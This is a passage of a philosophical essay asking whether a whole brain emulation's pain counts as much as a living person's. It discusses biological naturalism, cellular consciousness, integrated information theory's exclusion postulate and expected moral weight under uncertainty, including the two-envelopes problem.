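Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, summarise Seth's view as the idea that consciousness may be restricted to systems that have to regulate their own physiology. A brain has to keep its body's temperature, oxygen and blood sugar within narrow limits. Regulation is also needed at every smaller scale, because each cell must maintain itself. Biologists call a system's continual production of its own parts *autopoiesis*.

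If regulation extends to every level of the brain, there may be no level at which engineers can separate the mind from the cells that run it. Seth, quoted in *Only what is alive can be conscious*, says that people imposed the division between software and hardware when they designed computers, but that no selection pressure favored such a division in brains, where maintaining it would use energy. He adds that only the order of the steps matters in a computation. Engineers could therefore pause the woman's emulation halfway through the burn and restart it a year later without its noticing, whereas her own neurons would die within minutes if their metabolism stopped.

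These differences are real, but being able to pause the emulation doesn't show that it feels nothing while it is running. *Can artificial systems become conscious?* makes a similar point about metabolism. A simulation only represents metabolism with numbers, but this physical difference alone doesn't show that experience needs actual metabolism.

*Why AI will never be conscious*, an interview with Seth, points out that some neurons interact with metabolism, so a complete simulation of a brain would have to simulate metabolism too, and perhaps silicon can't do that. This may be a serious practical objection to building emulations, but it would no longer apply if engineers did include whatever effects metabolism has on the woman's signals.

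Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, therefore separate two forms of biological naturalism. On the weaker form, consciousness depends on how a system is organised, and biology matters because only living matter can have that organisation. If so, nobody could build the woman's emulation. On the stronger form, a system could have the same organisation and still feel nothing because it had the wrong mechanisms. Chandaria and colleagues say Seth develops a version of the stronger form. Only the stronger form could rule out consciousness in a working emulation, and the difficulty of simulating metabolism doesn't support that form.

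### Physical fields

Some critics of emulation think it leaves out something physical but not particularly biological. Parra (2025), in *It's time to say goodbye to "functionally equivalent artificial neurons"*, argues that a neuron's electric field directly affects its neighbours (*ephaptic coupling*), and that ordinary neural networks leave this out. He also thinks the medium affects how fast a brain can process information. For example, a self-driving car that takes seconds to recognise a pedestrian isn't equivalent to one that takes milliseconds. Simulating every field exactly might take longer than the age of the universe. He compares the brain to a laser beam, whose full causal behaviour only another laser beam can reproduce. He tentatively concludes that the fundamental fields of physics are themselves fields of experience.

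Derek Shiller, of Rethink Priorities, commented that facts about consciousness ought to influence our beliefs about it. When the woman says that her hand hurts, her belief that it hurts moves the muscles of her throat, so the belief must involve whole neurons. If her pain consists of quantum effects, those effects have to affect particular neurons in a very targeted way for her belief to depend on her pain. Shiller sees no obvious mechanism for this, and without one, her belief that she is in pain would not depend on whether she is.

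Parra answered that the mechanism probably won't be obvious, because fundamental physics is so complicated, and he suggested that quantum entanglement joins the parts of an experience together. But that wouldn't explain how the experience makes someone say "seven". He also cites a finding that xenon is a much weaker anaesthetic when its nuclei have spin, a quantum property. If that is right, a quantum property can affect whether an animal stays awake. But staying awake shows in the animal's signals, so an emulation would only have to include the effect.

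Johnjoe McFadden has a better answer to Shiller. He proposes that consciousness is information integrated in the brain's electromagnetic field, and that the field changes how readily neurons fire, so the woman's pain could affect what she says. But an emulation that speaks as she does must then reproduce the field's influence, and it could do so with a few extra terms in its equations. It would believe it was in pain without having the field. Either a calculated field is enough for consciousness, or Shiller's problem returns, because beliefs like hers don't depend on whether the field is really there. Neither Parra nor McFadden gives living cells a special status, and McFadden's theory might allow a machine to be conscious if its hardware produced and used the right fields.

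### What an experiment could show

Klatzmann and Doerig (2026), in *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, ask which of these views anyone could test. They divide biological naturalism into two types:

- *Type A*: a machine could process information exactly as a brain does, but only the biological version would be conscious.
- *Type B*: biology matters because it allows kinds of information processing that nothing else can achieve.

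Suppose surgeons replace a part of a patient's brain that is crucial for consciousness with a chip that processes information the same way. The patient still insists on being conscious and performs as before in every experiment. On a Type A view, the patient's experience may still have changed or disappeared. Chalmers used a similar case to argue that the experience would remain. Klatzmann and Doerig conclude only that no experiment could support the claim that it had disappeared, because all experiments on consciousness ultimately rely on what people report or do.

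Klatzmann and Doerig think medicine is getting closer to such cases. Researchers have put electrodes in the visual cortex of a blind patient, who reported simple visual experiences. Klatzmann and Doerig say that a defender of Type A must always doubt such reports. That seems too strong, because the electrodes stimulated living neurons, which could produce the experience even on a Type A view. The problem becomes serious only when chips replace the neurons.

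A Type B view is testable, but its defenders have to show that some feature is unique to biology *and* that it matters for consciousness. Experiments have linked consciousness to how neurons combine inputs to different parts of their dendrites, for example, but nobody has shown that a machine couldn't do the same. Other features may be very hard to build into machines, but nobody has shown that consciousness depends on them. Klatzmann and Doerig note that brains vary continuously while digital computers work in steps. The atmosphere also varies continuously, and its weather is chaotic, yet digital models capture how hurricanes form and how fast they move. Defenders of autopoiesis must likewise say what it enables a brain to do, or their view becomes Type A.

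Does it count against a Type A view that nobody can test it? Either a particular tyrannosaur sneezed on the day it died or it didn't, though we will never find out. Klatzmann and Doerig accept that Type A could be true, and call it "scientifically inert" rather than false. The patient's reports don't support the opposite view either. Let $N$ be the view that consciousness needs the biology, $F$ the view that the information processing is enough, and $E$ everything the patient says and does. Then

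$$\frac{P(N \mid E)}{P(F \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid N)}{P(E \mid F)} \times \frac{P(N)}{P(F)}$$

Both views predict the same behaviour, so the first fraction on the right is 1 and the odds don't change. If Block began at 50% for each view, he would still be at 50% after the operation. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) reports a formal argument by Ganesh that starts from a similar problem. In every case where we confidently attribute consciousness, the computation and the physical conditions occur together, so the data can't show which one is responsible.

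Even having the operation oneself wouldn't help. If the surgeons later put the living tissue back, the patient would remember continuous pain, because the chip would have sent the same signals to the parts of the brain that store memories.

Untestability therefore mainly makes it harder to know that a Type A view is true. It also gives us a less direct reason to doubt any *particular* Type A view, because such views are easy to invent. One could say that consciousness requires carbon, an evolutionary history, or potassium. Klatzmann and Doerig note that all the conscious beings we know of live on Earth, which is no reason to think that only Earth can support consciousness. Suppose we follow Block in giving a 50% probability to the view that consciousness requires some subcomputational mechanism, and we can think of ten equally plausible candidates, only one of which is right. Each would get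 5%. Dividing the probability this way doesn't make an emulation that lacks all ten any more likely to be conscious, but it makes a confident claim about ion pumps hard to defend.

### Frogs and aliens

In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel sorts biological naturalism into two "flavors" by a slightly different test. He asks whether a computer could match a conscious animal in *broad-brush* functions, meaning its behaviour and the larger features of its thinking, such as long-term memory. On Flavor One it couldn't, while on Flavor Two it could but would still feel nothing because it would lack some fine-grained process. The view that molecules process information in a unique way that never shows in broad-brush behaviour would be Type B for Klatzmann and Doerig but Flavor Two for Schwitzgebel.

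He thinks Flavor One is possible but speculative. Its defenders have to name a function that consciousness requires and show that computers can't realistically achieve it. Ordinary computers seem able to perform most of the leading scientific candidates, such as making information available throughout the brain or monitoring one's own mental states. If frogs are conscious, defenders must also hold that no ordinary computer could ever match a frog's abilities, even roughly.

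Schwitzgebel opposes Flavor Two with an argument about aliens that he developed with Jeremy Pober. In a universe this large, sophisticated creatures have plausibly evolved many times, in many different materials. It would be a remarkable coincidence if only humans, or humans and a few others, were conscious while the rest behaved just as intelligently without feeling anything. So consciousness probably doesn't require our exact chemistry. Someone who accepts this but still rules out consciousness in computer chips has to explain why.

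The argument works well against a requirement for potassium or DNA. It works less well against Seth's view, because creatures that evolved would presumably be alive. They would take in energy, maintain their bodies and die if they stopped doing so. A biological naturalist can accept that all of them are conscious and still deny that the emulation is.

Schwitzgebel has another objection that does apply to Seth's stronger form. We might expect consciousness to do something important in a mind. On Flavor Two, two beings can learn, talk, cooperate and plan equally well although only one is conscious, so none of these abilities requires consciousness. He thinks this is possible but not the most natural conclusion, and that anyone who holds it needs an argument. Defenders could say that pain does have a function in the woman, and that something else performs that function in the emulation. That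 is consistent, but they still have to explain why the substitute isn't pain.

### Which process?

These proposals match Tomasik's four examples of low-level activity only in part.

| Proposal | What experience would need | Where pumps and transcription come in |
|---|---|---|
| Searle | Whatever powers of the brain cause consciousness | He doesn't single them out |
| Block | Perhaps alternating electrical and chemical signals | Pumps maintain the supply of ions, and transcription replaces worn-out parts |
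| Seth | Probably a living, self-regulating system | Both help to keep cells alive, as many other processes do |
| McFadden | Information integrated in an electromagnetic field | Pumps maintain the ion differences that drive the currents |
| Parra | The right physical fields | Gene expression appears in a footnote that lists further processes in neurons |

Block's suggestion concerns one of Tomasik's examples, the movement of neurotransmitters. The biochemist Nick Lane comes closest to giving a reason why ion pumping would matter. According to Chandaria and colleagues, he traces the roots of sentience to the way all living cells maintain themselves through electrical gradients across their membranes, which ion pumps help to sustain. But sentience need not still require what it originated from. Writing no longer needs clay, for example, though the earliest known writing was on it. Every bacterium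 also maintains a gradient, so a gradient can't be enough for pain, and Lane would have to explain why the emulation can't feel pain without one.

Nobody in this debate offers a comparable reason to think that consciousness needs gene transcription. Seth's argument includes transcription only as one of the many ways a cell maintains itself. Transcription is too slow to affect the woman's first stab of pain, so someone who thinks it is necessary would have to say that she couldn't feel that pain without transcription happening in her neurons, regardless of its effects.

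A process can be necessary for life without being necessary for experience in general. The woman would die without a heart, but that doesn't show that an emulation needs one to feel pain. If a drug stopped every pump in her brain for half a second, while electrodes supplied the small current that the pumps normally produce, her neurons could go on firing on the ions already in place, and she would swear just as loudly. Someone who thinks the pain would stop holds a Type A view about pumps and needs a reason that no experiment could supply. Someone who thinks it would continue accepts that pain doesn't require pumping at the same moment, but may say that it requires the ion differences that earlier pumping built up. An emulation can represent those differences, so the question would then be whether representing them is enough.

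## Whether cells could count in addition to the brain they compose

The woman's pumps and genes might matter even if they add nothing to her pain, because the cells they keep alive might have feelings of their own. Her emulation's pain would then count as much as hers, but her brain would also contain billions of cells with feelings, which the emulation lacks. For these cells to make her burn matter more than the emulation's, they would have to feel something while they are parts of a brain and be worse off when she is in pain.

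### Minds in single cells

The psychologist Arthur Reber proposed the Cellular Basis of Consciousness (CBC) theory in 2016. According to *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria*, its supporters hold that every living organism, down to single cells, is conscious and has pleasant or unpleasant experiences. In *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains*, Baluška, Miller and Reber (2021) look for the physical basis of these experiences inside the cell. *Vitalism and cognition in a conscious universe* describes their two "nanobrains" as the cell's outer membrane and the envelope around the nucleus with its attached protein fibres. Ion pumps would play a supporting role by maintaining the ion differences that make the outer membrane excitable. Gene transcription, which happens inside the nucleus, has no special place in the theory.

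One argument for the theory appeals to common descent. Life began once, and *The CBC theory and its entailments* argues that sentience did too, in the first cells, and passed to everything that evolved from them. But common descent doesn't show when a trait first appeared, since animals with bones also descend from the first cells, which had no bones.

*The CBC theory and its entailments* also describes a human mind as an aggregation of cellular consciousnesses. If that is right, the cells may not count in addition to the woman, because her experience consists of theirs. Adding their experiences to hers would count them twice, like adding a family's income to the incomes of its members.

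Two other theories start from the unity of experience. The woman feels the heat, sees the pan and hears it sizzle all at once, but the signals are in different neurons. The medical researcher Jonathan Edwards argued in 2005 that they can come together only in the dendrites of a single cell, where thousands of signals meet. He concluded that individual cells have experiences but the brain as a whole does not. In 2006 the neurologist Steven Sevush proposed that each neuron is conscious of a pattern of electrical activity in its own dendrites. Most neurons would have very simple experiences, but certain neurons at the front of the cortex would each have an experience as rich as a person's. Their experiences would be much the same, so their combined output would look like the work of a single mind.

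The ingredients of an experience may not have to be in one place. The woman's experience might be unified because she can use what she sees and what she feels together, for instance to pull her hand away from that particular pan. But if Edwards or Sevush is right, her pain belongs to her neurons, and there is no larger subject for them to count in addition to. Her emulation might also contain subjects at the level of single neurons, if representing a pattern across the dendrites is enough. A model with thousands of compartments represents such a pattern, but a leaky integrate-and-fire unit doesn't, because it has only one voltage.

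The biologist Tecumseh Fitch makes a more modest claim. In 2008 he coined the term "nano-intentionality" for the ability of a cell with a nucleus to rearrange its structure in ways that benefit it, for example after damage. He sees this as a microscopic form of goal-directedness that no existing computer component has. But he presents it as a building block of minds, and a cell could have this ability without feeling anything.

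Biologists have criticised the CBC theory sharply. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (2024), in *Cell consciousness*, conclude that its supporters' arguments lack evidence or conflict with established facts. *Debunking a myth*, which is mainly about plants, gives more specific objections:

- Cells have molecules that detect chemicals, but detecting something isn't the same as consciously perceiving it.
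- Supporters assume that what a cell does is either rigidly fixed or conscious, although cell chemistry can adjust flexibly to circumstances without any consciousness.
- Cells show only simple learning, such as responding less to a stimulus that keeps recurring, and behavioural scientists don't take this as a sign of consciousness.

Supporters can't rely on differences between individual cells either. Critics cited in *The need for a new perspective on decision-making in bacteria* attribute these to chance differences in how much of each protein a cell contains. Together, these points leave little reason to think that cells feel anything, though they don't rule it out.

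### Conscious parts of a brain

Groups of neurons are better candidates than single cells, since some adult insects have fewer than 10,000 neurons. Rethink Priorities has examined the hypothesis that a human brain contains *conscious subsystems*, parts with experiences that the person can neither notice nor report. The argument for it has two premises:

1. Some parts of a brain would be conscious if they worked in isolation.
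2. Anything that would be conscious in isolation is still conscious when it is part of a larger conscious system.

The China brain supports the second premise, since citizens wouldn't lose consciousness just by passing messages.

If there could be many subsystems, even a low probability might matter. Suppose there is one for every 220 million neurons, the number in a chicken's brain. A human brain would then have about 400. If each premise has a 20% chance of being true, the expected number of subjects in a human brain is

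$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 400 + (1 - 0.2 \times 0.2) \times 1 \approx 17$$

If each subsystem had only 10,000 neurons, there would be 8.6 million of them. Even if each premise, and the claim that such small subsystems are enough, had only a 5% chance of being true, the expected number would be about 1,076.

Rethink Priorities nevertheless gives the hypothesis a very low probability. Much of the support for the first premise comes from research showing that signals that loop back to earlier stages of processing often accompany people's *reports* of experience. This doesn't imply that every loop is conscious. If every loop were, electrons would be conscious whenever they influenced one another. Functionalism doesn't support the premise either. A piece of human brain may have as many neurons as a fruit fly, but it evolved to serve the rest of the brain, not to run a fly's body, so it is very unlikely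 to have the same relations between inputs, internal states and outputs as the fly's brain.

Rethink Priorities recommends not acting on the conscious subsystems hypothesis for now. Other animals would have conscious subsystems too, and the theories that support subsystems also make it more likely that mites and ants are conscious, so the hypothesis doesn't clearly favour humans. Someone could also propose the opposite theory, that animals with small brains feel more intensely because they have fewer ways to soften a feeling. Because there is so little evidence, Rethink Priorities suggests staying roughly neutral between types of brain, or at least strictly limiting the resources that depend on the hypothesis.

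Whatever its probability, the hypothesis gives the woman no clear advantage over her emulation. The emulation copies the signals of all her neurons, so every group of 10,000 neurons in her brain has a counterpart that exchanges the same signals. On a functionalist view, her brain would contain extra subjects only if they were too small for the emulation to copy. The first premise is least plausible at that scale, because an ion pump only repeats the same four steps, whereas an insect's brain can steer a body through the world.

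### The problem of what to count

Tomasik thinks that everything is conscious to at least a tiny degree, so he doesn't need to show that cells pass a threshold for consciousness. In *Fuzzy, Nested Minds Problematize Utilitarian Aggregation* (2015), he calls this view functionalist panpsychism and adds that conscious minds can be parts of bigger ones, as the citizens are in the China brain.

He admits this makes it hard to add up welfare. The usual method, which he calls "hacky", is to pick out levels of organisation, find the fairly unified individuals at each level, weight them by how sentient they seem, and add the results. But the total depends on which individuals we pick out. If each of the woman's neurons counts, each pair of neurons might count too. Her 86 billion neurons form about $3.7 \times 10^{21}$ pairs. If a pair counted for only a billionth as much as a single neuron, the pairs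 would still outweigh the neurons by about 43 to 1.

Tomasik considers several solutions but is not satisfied with any of them. The most relevant is to describe the processing involved in each kind of experience and count only the smallest systems that carry it out. The woman's body plus a little air in front of her forehead would not be an extra subject, because her body is enough without the air. For a pain like hers, the smallest system would presumably include many neurons, so no single neuron would qualify. A cell or a pump could still count if some much simpler feeling needed only the processing inside it, but someone who wants to count pumps would then have to say what that feeling is.

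### How integrated information theory picks one scale

Neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's integrated information theory (IIT) avoids this problem by ruling out nested minds. In *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0*, Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues (2022) start from features they think every experience must have, and infer what a conscious physical system must be like. One feature is that an experience is definite. For example, someone looking at a room experiences what they see, but not what is behind their head. The corresponding physical requirement is the *exclusion postulate*, which allows only one of any group of overlapping systems to be conscious.

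To choose that system, the theory uses *integrated information*, written $\varphi_s$. Roughly, this measures how much of a system's causal power over itself would be lost if someone divided it where the division made least difference. If two halves of a system don't affect each other, separating them loses nothing, so $\varphi_s$ is zero. A set of units $S$ is conscious only if $\varphi_s(S)$ is above zero and

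$$\varphi_s(S) > \varphi_s(T) \quad \text{for every other set } T \text{ that overlaps } S$$

Such a set is called a *complex*. The rule applies to scale as well as boundaries. *Shannon information and integrated information* (2024) explains that a complex has units of one definite size, typically large and made up of many smaller ones. According to *Only what exists can cause* (2022), exclusion also rules out descriptions of the same system that use smaller units and shorter time steps.

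We might expect the smallest units always to win, since they include every detail. But Hoel, Albantakis and colleagues (2016), in *Can the macro beat the micro?*, argue that causal power can be greater at a larger scale. A small example shows how, using a simpler measure than $\varphi_s$. Imagine a device with eight states. From any of the first seven it jumps at random to one of those seven, and from the eighth it never moves. Learning that the device is in one of the first seven states rules out only one of the eight possible next states, which is worth about 0.19 bits of information. Learning that it is in the eighth rules out seven, which is worth 3 bits. If all eight states are equally likely, the average is

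$$\frac{7 \times 0.19 + 3}{8} \approx 0.54 \text{ bits}$$

If we treat the first seven states as one, the device has only two states, and each fully determines the next. This coarser description scores a full bit, more than the detailed one, because it leaves out the randomness.

The molecules in a neuron also jostle at random, and much of this randomness averages out when the cell fires, so neurons might be better units than molecules. Nobody has calculated this for a brain, and Albantakis and colleagues consider scales from whole brain regions down to molecules and atoms. But an ion pump inside a neuron wouldn't be a separate subject in either case. If the woman's complex consists of neurons, the pump can't have its own experience because it overlaps the complex. If the complex consists of molecules, the pump might be part of her mind.

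Exclusion leaves open whether cells outside the complex are conscious. Each cell in her skin might have a tiny experience if it is integrated enough. If her complex broke up under general anaesthesia, some of her neurons might become conscious when she lost consciousness. Under IIT, her body could therefore contain other conscious entities, but not among the neurons that carry her pain.

Tomasik's claim about the China brain conflicts with exclusion. If the nation became more integrated than any of its citizens, exclusion would imply that they all lost consciousness, even though they would go on thinking and talking as before. A defender of IIT could say that people passing messages would never be as integrated as a single brain, so only the citizens would be conscious. That may be true, but it still seems strange that better connections between people could in principle make them unconscious.

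### Exclusion and the emulation

IIT's supporters also deny that an ordinary computer could feel the woman's pain. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) summarises the argument by Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch that the computer as a whole has very little integrated information, because each transistor's next state depends on only a tiny part of the rest of the machine. They hold that this is true whatever program the computer runs, even a perfect simulation of a human brain. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a worked example by Findlay and colleagues in which a computer simulates a small integrated system but has a fundamentally different causal structure.

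But this doesn't mean a mind needs living cells. Hardware with the right physical connections could be conscious without pumps or genes.

No test of the emulation's behaviour could confirm that it feels nothing, so IIT is open to the same objection as other views that separate experience from function. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* repeats the reply that healthy adults can check their reports against their own experience, whereas a substitute system would lack this check. That gives the woman a reason to trust her reports, but it doesn't show that the emulation's are false.

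Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, agree with IIT's supporters that consciousness must depend on a system's own organisation and not on how an observer describes it. They illustrate this with two binary variables, $x$ and $y$, and an input $u$:

$$x_{t+1} = y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = x_t \oplus u_t$$

The operation $\oplus$ gives 1 if exactly one of its inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. One machine stores $x$ and $y$ in two registers and overwrites them at each step. Another has separate components for every step, so signals only move forward. Both give the same outputs for as many steps as the second machine has components for. An engineer can change everything that follows in the first machine by holding the $y$ register at 1, but would have to hold a whole series of components in the second, because no single component plays the role of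 $y$ throughout.

Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on internal organisation of this kind, a simulation with the same organisation has the same experience, even if it doesn't match the original molecule by molecule. IIT's supporters could accept that the woman's emulation has her organisation at the scale of simulated neurons, but reply that this is the wrong scale. If the transistors form more integrated systems at a finer scale, exclusion rules out the emulated woman being conscious.

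Kanai and Ma accept that the answer depends on whether exclusion is true. They don't assume it is, and they leave open that one system could be conscious at several scales. They also question whether transistors are the right units, since some combination of hardware variables might describe the computer's own organisation better. But they have no rule of their own for choosing the right scale.

So exclusion causes trouble for the idea that the emulation's pain counts in full but only the woman has companions. If exclusion is true, the neurons in her complex can't be companions, and an emulation on an ordinary computer probably feels nothing. If it is false, both her cells and the emulated woman could have experiences, but so could small parts of the computer, and the emulation might then have companions too.

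### What could be bad for a neuron

Even if the woman's neurons do feel something, her burn might not be bad for them. In his essay on brain size, Tomasik pictures a human brain as a million "insects", each with 100,000 neurons. At an ordinary moment, 100,000 of these insects are suffering. When somebody punches the person in the face, the number rises to 200,000, and the other 800,000 aren't suffering.

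Tomasik made up the numbers, but parts of a brain do different things during an injury. Some signal danger, some suppress those signals, and many do unrelated things. A part that signals danger isn't necessarily suffering, since it may be doing what it evolved to do.

It is even harder to say what would be bad for a single neuron. A supporter of the CBC theory might point to the lack of what cells need, such as oxygen, glucose and an intact membrane. But whether a neuron has these has little to do with how the person feels. A happy diver at the end of a long breath-hold may have neurons that are short of oxygen, and a stroke can kill many neurons without causing any pain. When the woman burns her hand, the neurons in her brain stay well supplied, and the cells that fare worst are the skin cells killed by the pan. If cells matter for their own sake, those deaths are bad even if a painkiller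 stops the burn from hurting.

Pumping doesn't distinguish pain from pleasure either. Pumps work harder in the neurons that respond to the burn, and in the neurons that respond to music when she enjoys a song. If the extra pumping were bad for a cell, her enjoyment would be bad for some of her cells, and if it were good for a cell, her pain would be good for some of them. Functionalists hold that a neuron's activity is part of pain because of how it connects to the rest of the brain, and the emulation copies those connections.

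The case for a pump having interests of its own is even weaker than the case for a cell. A cell repairs itself and can die, so perhaps things can go well or badly for it in some minimal sense, whereas a pump only works or fails, and the cell replaces it when it wears out.

Cells could matter more to the value of the woman's life than to the badness of her burn. Tomasik distinguishes the moral weight of an injury from the weight of an animal's existence, and thinks brain size matters more to the second. If neurons have lives worth living, killing the woman would end billions of good lives, while deleting the emulation would end none. If their lives are mostly bad, that would be a reason to prefer the emulation. But neither possibility gives a doctor a reason to treat her burn first.

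## Comparing a brain with its emulation under uncertainty

Suppose a doctor has one dose of a painkiller that would work on either the woman or her emulation. The doctor doesn't know whether the emulation feels anything, or whether pumps and genes make the woman's pain count for more, but must choose before either question is settled. One way to choose is to put a number on each uncertainty and combine the two.

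### From two doubts to one number

Let $p$ be the probability that consciousness requires some biological process that the emulation leaves out. Let $s$ be the share of the woman's moral weight that such processes supply if consciousness doesn't require them. If she has a weight of 1, the emulation's expected weight is

$$(1-p)(1-s)$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $s = 0.1$, this comes to $0.7 \times 0.9 = 0.63$. The doctor should then treat the woman before one emulation, but should treat two emulations before her, since their combined expected weight is 1.26. Both inputs are invented. The value of $p$ depends on arguments about whether consciousness needs biology, and the value of $s$ depends on arguments about whether more processing makes an experience count for more, but neither debate yields a precise figure.

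The formula gives no weight to an emulation that feels nothing, which some philosophers would dispute. In *The Moral Status of Whole Brain Emulations*, Gidney discusses Phenumb, a character invented by the philosopher Peter Carruthers. Phenumb pursues goals as other people do, but feels no satisfaction when he succeeds and no frustration when he fails. Carruthers thinks we should still sympathise with him when his plans collapse, because what matters is that he didn't get what he wanted. Gidney disagrees and argues that a conscious being has significantly higher moral status than one that differs only in never being conscious. Anyone who sides with Carruthers can give an unfeeling emulation some weight $k$, which adds $pk$ to the total. If $k$ is 0.1, the emulation's expected weight rises from 0.63 to 0.66.

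### Replacing people with emulations

Suppose everyone in a city agrees to swap their brain for an emulation. On the same numbers, the city has a 70% chance of keeping 90% of its value and a 30% chance of keeping nothing. It keeps 63% in expectation, but 63% is not one of the possible results.

The city could make up for the 10% loss by letting everyone live about 11% longer. But if the emulations feel nothing, extra years won't help, and the citizens will still say they are happy. Gidney argues that neither experiments nor the main philosophical alternative can determine whether an emulation is conscious. If that is right, the city might never discover its mistake. It could limit the possible loss by replacing only half of its people, since half of its value would survive even in the worst case.

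We also can't work out from these sums what anyone may do to the woman. Even if her emulation mattered as much as she does, it would be wrong for engineers to kill her to make it.

The comparison changes if the matter in one brain could support many emulations, say 1,000. If $s$ is 0.9, each conscious emulation counts for a tenth of a brain, so together they count for 100 brains. But extra copies don't reduce the risk that $p$ represents, because if one emulation feels nothing for lack of biology, none of the others feel anything either.

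| $p$ | $s$ | Expected value of 1,000 emulations, in brains | Possible values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 100 | 100 for certain |
| 0.9 | 0 | 100 | 1,000 (10% chance) or 0 (90% chance) |
| 0.3 | 0.1 | 630 | 900 (70% chance) or 0 (30% chance) |

The first two rows have the same average, but someone deciding whether to replace a brain with 1,000 emulations might reasonably accept the replacement in the first case and refuse it in the second.

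A large enough $s$ could cancel the emulations' advantage in numbers. Leuenberger (2021), in *The Substrate-Prior of Consciousness*, argues that a realistic digital emulation would be "orders of magnitude less conscious" than a living brain. If it had a thousandth as much experience, 1,000 emulations would be worth one brain. But Leuenberger's claim is about the *expected* quantity of experience, which corresponds to the whole product $(1-p)(1-s)$. A figure of one thousandth could mean that every emulation has a thousandth of the experience, or that there is one chance in a thousand that they all have as much as a person, and the city's decision could depend on which is true.

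### Minds that cost little to keep

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives several reasons to think that digital minds could get far more well-being than humans from the same resources. Software is easy to copy, so a population of digital minds could grow as fast as its owners could build hardware. A digital mind needs no food or housing. With enough hardware, it might also think thousands of times faster than a human, and so experience thousands of years in one calendar year.

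They imagine that the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could keep ten digital minds running for a year, which is 120 times as much life. Even at an expected weight of 0.63 each, the digital minds would still count for about 76 times as much as the woman. If $p$ stayed at 0.3, her sub-neuronal processes would have to account for almost 99% of her weight for spending the energy on her to do as much good.

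This would strain ordinary ideas of fairness. Shulman and Bostrom consider an equal basic income for humans and digital minds. If the digital minds multiplied quickly, each share could fall below what a human needs to survive. If the government instead spent the money where it did the most good, it might fund a year of life for a digital mind rather than a day for a human. They accept that a mind built very differently from ours might call for different treatment, but say this doesn't apply to minds very similar to human ones, such as brain emulations.

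Shulman and Bostrom use the term *super-beneficiary* for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* points out that this definition is about individuals, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's first reason for expecting super-beneficiaries is that digital minds could outnumber us. The distinction matters for the 1,000 emulations because none of them has a stronger claim than the woman. They outweigh her only if their claims can be added together, and a doctor who thinks numbers shouldn't decide such cases could still treat her first.

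We also don't have to create the 1,000 emulations. On a strict *person-affecting* view, we have duties only to people who already exist, so the happiness new minds would enjoy gives us no reason to create them. Shulman and Bostrom object that this view would also give us no reason to protect future generations from climate change. They find it more plausible to give existing people extra weight without ignoring everyone else.

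Emulations may also remain expensive for a long time. The forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that each human emulation would need the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100 graphics processors and cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour. Running one around the clock for a year would cost about $175 million to $700 million. Even at five times normal speed, the estimate's maximum, each year of experience would cost at least $35 million. At those prices, the same amount of money would help far more biological people than emulations.

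### The two-envelopes problem

The calculations so far use one brain as the unit of weight. Suppose that an emulation is equally likely to be worth 1 brain or 0.01 of a brain. The average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0.01) = 0.505 \text{ brains}$$

But we could have used one emulation as the unit. A brain is then equally likely to be worth 1 emulation or 100, so its average worth is 50.5 emulations. By this calculation, an emulation is worth $1/50.5$, or about 0.02, of a brain.

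If the doctor has to choose between the woman and ten emulations, the two averages favor different choices, even though the doctor's opinions about pumps and consciousness are the same in both. The first makes the ten emulations together worth about five times as much as the woman, and the second makes her worth about fifty emulations.

The puzzle is named after a problem in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and you are holding one of them. The other seems equally likely to contain double your amount or half of it, which averages 1.25 times what you have, so you should swap. But after swapping, you could reason the same way and swap back.

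Tomasik applies the problem to animals in Reducing Suffering's *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty*, and he thinks the solution depends on what we are uncertain about. Averaging works if we have one standard of value and are unsure only of the facts. Suppose one stone weighs a kilogram and another weighs either a kilogram or ten grams, with equal probability. The second stone's expected weight is 505 grams. The first stone is on average 50.5 times as heavy as the second, but that ratio is large only because the second stone might be very light, since the first weighs a kilogram either way.

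Moral uncertainty is different because there may be nothing whose weight stays fixed across moral views. Suppose the doctor is torn between two views. On the equal view, a brain and an emulation each count for 1. On the unequal view, a brain counts for 100 times as much as an emulation. We can write the unequal view as "brain 1, emulation 0.01" or as "brain 100, emulation 1", and both versions always lead to the same choice. But they can give opposite results when we average them with the equal view, and nothing in either view determines which version to use.

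So a realist about consciousness can defend the doctor's calculation of 0.63 more easily than Tomasik can. A realist can treat $p$ as uncertainty about a fact. The woman's burn hurts her just as much whether or not the emulation feels anything, so her pain can serve as the fixed unit. Using the emulation as the unit would not work, because it might have no weight at all, and a brain would then be worth infinitely many emulations. Even a one-in-a-million chance of that would make the average infinite, and no number of emulations could then outweigh one person.

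A realist may not be able to treat $s$ the same way. If pumps multiply the weight of a pain without changing how it feels, the woman can't tell from her burn whether the multiplier is large. One could still use brains as the unit, on the grounds that our ordinary judgements about how bad pain is come from human cases. A doctor who learned that pumps supply 99% of a pain's weight would probably conclude that the emulation's burn matters less than it seemed, not that human burns are a hundred times worse than everyone thought. But an emulated doctor could start from emulated pain and conclude that human burns are a hundred times worse. The two doctors could then disagree about whom to treat, even if they agreed about all the probabilities.

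*Solution to the two envelopes problem for moral weights* points out that expected values can differ radically depending on the common unit, and that whatever valuation we use across the possibilities "must be explicitly stated, and hopefully justified". It adds that measuring in units of human welfare tends to give animals more priority than measuring in units of animal welfare. The same happens with emulations, which are worth 0.505 of a brain in human units and 0.02 of a brain in emulation units. *The moral two envelopes problem and the moral weights* agrees with Tomasik that some kinds of averaging are inappropriate, but argues that the problem doesn't affect the Moral Weight Project's methods.

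### Deciding without a common unit

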